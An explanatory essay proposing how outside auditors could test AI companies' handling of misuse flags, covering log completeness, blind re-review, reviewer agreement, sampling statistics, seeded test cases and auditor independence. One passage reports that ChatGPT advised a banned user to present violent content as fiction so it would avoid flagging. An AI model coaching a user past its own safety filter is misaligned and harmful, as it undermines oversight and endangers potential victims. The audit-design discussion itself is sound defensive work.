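Individual misuse decisions are outside the scope of all four assessments. OpenAI wrote that the assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). METR will read monitoring records, but these cover how a model behaved during one large training run. Outside proposals have a similar focus. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends starting with at least three areas: the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment.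 Those priorities are reasonable if the main worry is that an AI system escapes its developer's control, but they don't cover how staff handle a customer who may be planning a murder.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies first made them in September, in an accord with the White House, which announced no means of enforcing them, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

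"Model safety" would not ordinarily cover whether a reviewer should have called the police. But the companies will write the auditors' contracts within weeks, and the published commitments don't prevent them from adding misuse decisions to the audits.

### Claims that an auditor can test

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer make specific safety claims, which outside evaluators then try to verify or disprove. The same approach would suit misuse decisions. An auditor could test claims such as "a person reads every violence flag within 24 hours" or "no manager closes a case against a reviewer's advice without writing down why", but not "we take threats seriously". The company should make these claims before the auditor arrives, so that it can't adjust them to fit the results.

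The tests below are proposals based on ordinary audit practice and statistics. Nobody is known to have run them together on an AI company's misuse decisions, so any account of their practical difficulties is partly guesswork.

### Whether the case log is complete

An auditor has to test the case log first, because most of the other tests draw their files from it. Financial auditors trace entries in the accounts back to receipts to find invented entries, and trace receipts forward to the accounts to find missing ones. An AI company is more likely to have missing cases than invented ones, so the auditor should start from records outside the log. The auditor could take 100 accounts from the list of banned users, 100 flags from the detector's raw output and every referral that police remember receiving, and look for each one in the log.

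If entries are missing from the log, either staff handle some cases informally or somebody has removed the entries. Even a complete log would omit conversations that the software never scanned, as TD Bank's alerts omitted transactions it didn't monitor. The auditor therefore also needs a list of every product, language and account type, showing which ones the software scans. The list should include business accounts even if the company can't read their conversations.

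The auditor can also start from criminal cases. The company would search for accounts belonging to people charged with serious attacks in the past year, and the auditor would check what the log contained about them. This could reveal a missed flag or a banned user's second account that no internal sample would find. The search would miss people who used false names. Because the auditor would judge each decision already knowing about the charges, the results would be good for finding gaps in the system but a poor basis for grading the reviewers.

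### Timeliness

To check whether a lab acted promptly, an auditor needs the times that software recorded for each flag, first reading, decision and referral. Police agencies can confirm when a referral reached them.

A lab's average decision time can hide flags that no one has reviewed. Suppose reviewers decide 90 of 100 flags within an hour and leave the other ten unread for a month. The lab can truthfully report an average decision time of under an hour, because the unread flags have no decision time. An auditor should count every flag, including those still open, and report the share that missed the deadline and the longest wait.

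Short review times can also result from careless reading, as happened on the FBI's tip line. The auditor should therefore check whether reviewers made more mistakes in the cases they closed fastest.

### Re-review without sight of the first decision

Auditors could have independent readers judge cases again without knowing what the company decided or what the user did later. The readers need both sides of the conversation, everything the first reviewer could have opened, and the rules in force at the time of the first review. The auditor has to choose the cases, because managers may pick easy ones, as one did in the FBI's national re-review.

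The batch must include cases that the company escalated. If it contained only closures, the readers would know the first decision in every case.

Outside auditors could have competent readers review flags the lab closed and measure the share they would have escalated. A disagreement doesn't prove that the first reviewer was wrong, so a third person should settle each one. Readers who know they are part of an audit will also read more carefully than someone on their sixtieth flag of the day, so if they find many mistakes, the cause may be the workload and not the reviewers' judgement. An audit can also miss mistakes, which is harder to notice. If the company trains the auditor's readers with its own examples, they may learn its blind spots and repeat the first reviewers' mistakes.

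An auditor may find a closed case that still looks dangerous. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That delay makes sense for a software flaw, and it would do no harm here as long as the auditor reports the case to the company the same day. The company's usual decider could then review the case again, and if they still refuse to act, the auditor should be able to use the same outside route as a dissenting reviewer.

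### Agreement between reviewers

The auditor can also test whether the outcome depends on which reviewer reads a case. Two reviewers judge the same files separately, and the auditor compares their answers.

| | Reviewer B escalates | Reviewer B closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A escalates | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Reviewer A closes | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 files out of 100, which sounds good. But if each had escalated ten files at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, since they would both have closed about 81 and both escalated about one. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

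kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers agreed on 90% of the files, and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.44, the reviewers share some understanding of the criteria, but they agreed on only five of the 15 files that either of them escalated. Whether a user's conversation among the other ten was escalated would depend on who read it.

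Kappa can also fall simply because dangerous cases are rare. Suppose two reviewers each escalate 90% of dangerous cases and 5% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half the cases in the batch are dangerous, their kappa is about 0.72. If 1% are, it drops to about 0.13, although the reviewers are just as accurate. A company could therefore raise its kappa by changing the mix of cases. The auditor should choose the mix, publish it, and print the full table of answers beside the kappa.

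High agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are right. Two reviewers who both treat anything labelled fiction as harmless will have a high kappa, but they will both miss any real misuse that carries that label.

### How many closures an auditor must read

An auditor who reads 300 randomly chosen closures and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that the company's true error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding no mistakes in 300 closures would be about 5% (0.99^300). When a sample contains no mistakes, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of files read.

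The sample is useful evidence about routine work. But a company that closes 500,000 flags a year with an error rate just under 1% would still make nearly 5,000 mistakes, and the sample can't show whether any of them was serious.

If one closure in 10,000 is a grave mistake, such as dropping the case of someone preparing an attack, the chance that 300 random files include at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.9999^300, or about 3%. An auditor who wanted a 95% chance would have to read about 30,000 files. At 20 minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for five people.

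Auditors can find far more grave mistakes by concentrating on the closed cases that are more likely to contain them. These include cases where the software score was very high, the user had earlier bans or repeated flags, a message mentioned a weapon together with a real person or place, or a reviewer wanted a referral. In the table, the company closes 500,000 cases a year, and 50 of them are grave mistakes. The auditor's criteria select 10,000 of these cases, including 30 of the 50 mistakes.

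| Closures the auditor samples from | Files read | Chance of drawing at least one grave mistake |
|---|---|---|
| All 500,000 | 300 | 3% |
| All 500,000 | 30,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 high-risk | 300 | 60% |
| 10,000 high-risk | 950 | 95% |

The improvement depends on how well the criteria identify mistakes. If the high-risk group contained only one of the 50 mistakes, reviewing it would be no better than reviewing a random sample. The auditor should set the criteria, since a company could choose ones that steer the audit away from its worst decisions.

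Auditors still need a random sample of the 490,000 closures that the criteria marked as ordinary, because the other 20 mistakes are spread among them. They have to report the results for the two groups separately. If they find six mistakes in 1,000 high-risk files and none in 300 ordinary ones, they can report an error rate of roughly 0.6% among high-risk closures and, with 95% confidence, below about 1% among the rest. A combined figure of six mistakes in 1,300 files would be meaningless, because it depends on how many files they chose to read from each group.

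### Below-threshold samples

An auditor who only re-reads closed cases will miss dangerous conversations that were never flagged. To check whether the cut-off for flagging is too high, the auditor can run the kind of below-threshold test that U.S. Bank abandoned. This requires the detector's scores for conversations it did not flag. The auditor should also ask when the company last ran such a test and whether it changed anything afterwards.

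Auditors who find no misuse just below the cut-off may be falsely reassured, because users who know how to avoid detection may score far below it. Follman reports that the Tumbler Ridge shooter used a second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first. According to Vennavally-Rao, ChatGPT explained why the content had been flagged and advised presenting violence as fictional or hypothetical so that it would "never get flagged again". If that advice worked, a sample from just below the cut-off would probably have missed the later conversations.

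The auditor should review some unflagged conversations, such as those from new accounts that share a device or payment card with a banned user. The auditor could also use a different language model to search for violent plans disguised as stories.

### Seeded test cases

An auditor can measure how many dangerous conversations the system catches by planting test cases written with help from threat-assessment specialists. If the auditor enters the cases through ordinary-looking accounts, the test covers both the detector and the reviewers. If the auditor places them directly in the review queue, it covers only the reviewers. Running both versions would show which stage misses cases.

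If staff escalate 72 of 90 seeded cases, the observed catch rate is 80%, and the true rate is probably between about 71% and 87%. With only ten cases, the range would be too wide to be useful.

Reviewers may recognise a seeded case because a new account has no months of ordinary questions about recipes and homework, or because they have heard that an audit is under way. The auditor could prepare the accounts well in advance and tell only one or two people at the company, who would stop any referral before it reached the police. Even then, the 80% applies only to the kinds of threat the auditor thought to write.

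### Overruled recommendations

The auditor also needs a list of every case in which the final decision differed from a reviewer's recommendation, including who made the decision and why. These cases are few enough to read in full. If reviewers were overruled in five of the invented chatbot's 107 weekly escalations, the auditor would have about 260 cases a year. At two hours each, one person could read them all in three months.

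Auditors could check whether managers overrule reviewers mostly in one direction. If managers blocked 50 police referrals that reviewers had recommended and ordered none that reviewers had opposed, the company may be reluctant to involve the police, or its reviewers may be too quick to recommend it. Re-reviewing the 50 files without seeing either opinion would help show which. The auditor should also check whether anyone responsible for public relations took part in these decisions.

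A short list of refused referrals can mislead, because reviewers who expect a manager to refuse may stop recommending referrals, or may ask the manager's opinion before writing anything down. Only private interviews are likely to reveal this. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", but a company has the least reason to approve interviews with the employees who would be most useful to an auditor here. Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined, and a misuse auditor would need at least the same right.

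### Signs of altered records

An auditor can detect later changes to the case log with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the log that changes if even one letter does. Each week, the company would compute a fingerprint of the whole log and send it to the auditor. A year later, the auditor would recompute it from the same entries in the stored log. If the two match, nobody has changed those entries. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the conversations, so the auditor would not have to hold any sensitive data.

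If the company has not been doing this, the auditor has to look for weaker signs. These include identical notes in dozens of files, a group of entries edited soon after a shooting made the news, and differences between the log and an old backup. Each can have an innocent explanation. The company may have moved to new software or deleted a user's data on request.

If a record's digital fingerprint matches the one taken when the record was made, that shows only that nobody has changed the record since. It doesn't show whether the recorded reason was true in the first place, or whether a manager gave instructions by phone that were never recorded.

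### Users' privacy

Each of these tests requires another stranger to read people's private conversations. Most of those people are harmless, which is a second reason to prefer 950 high-risk files to 30,000 random ones. Sampling below-threshold conversations is the most intrusive, because nothing in them triggered the company's software. A language model could read these conversations first and pass only the most worrying to a person.

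The company can't ask each user for permission, because that would reveal to hundreds of harmless people that staff had read their messages, and it might warn the rare dangerous one. The privacy policy would therefore have to explain the audits in advance. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act also restricts disclosure to private parties. If the Act covers chatbot conversations, the company would need to obtain users' consent through its terms or rely on another exception.

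Auditors can reduce the intrusion on users' privacy by working on the company's premises, taking no copies and replacing names with account numbers. They can't remove every detail, because they can't judge a threat against a school without knowing whether the school is real. Child abuse images need stricter treatment because possessing them is a crime. An auditor should check the log and leave viewing the images to people legally allowed to handle them.

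### Legal privilege

In the US, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. It could cover the most important part of a file, since a lawyer may well take part in a discussion about calling the police. A company also has a practical reason not to show legal advice to an outside auditor, because US courts have generally held that doing so waives the privilege. The victims' lawyers could then demand the same documents.

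Attorney-client privilege covers legal advice but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* in 1981. Those facts include who made the decision, when, and what the user had written. A company can therefore keep legal advice in a separate part of the record and show the auditor everything else. The auditor should count how often the company withholds something. If it withheld the reasons in 5% of ordinary cases but 60% of overruled recommendations, readers would learn something from the difference without seeing any legal advice.

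Companies can also hire the auditor through their lawyers and claim that the findings are privileged. That may encourage managers to be open about mistakes, but the public would learn nothing from the audit. A board committee should hire the auditor and agree in advance to publish the results.

### Who the auditor is

Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the companies that signed the White House accord did not define who may assess them or what independence requires. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods and accept outside checks on their own work, and she warns about firms reviewing controls they helped design. Her company sells this kind of assurance and would gain from accreditation rules that favour established firms. But the gap she describes is real, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

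OpenAI's pilot shows how hard independence is to judge from outside. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one obvious incentive, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for more access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. He also relays a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor should at least disclose a client's offer to buy it, even though refusing the offer can be read as a sign of independence.

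Auditing these decisions takes skills that no single kind of firm has. Accountants can test whether a log is complete and statisticians can design the samples, but judging whether a man's story about a housing office is a threat takes forensic psychologists and people who have investigated attacks. These specialists are few, and some already advise the AI companies, so a company and its auditor could easily end up relying on the same person.

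### What no audit can show

An auditor can re-review a case to measure whether trained people would have made the same decision with the same information, but can't determine what the user would have done. A decision can pass that test and still be followed by a killing. If a company closed a case and nothing happened, the closure may have been right, or the person may have changed their mind. If nothing happened after the company referred a user to the police, the police may have prevented an attack or frightened somebody harmless.

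An auditor also cannot determine where the referral threshold should be. The tests can help estimate how many more harmless people would be at risk of police visits if the threshold were lower, but neither auditors nor AI companies have special authority on whether that increase is acceptable.

Audits also tend to cover one company at a time, so two companies could pass every test while each holds half of the evidence about the same person.
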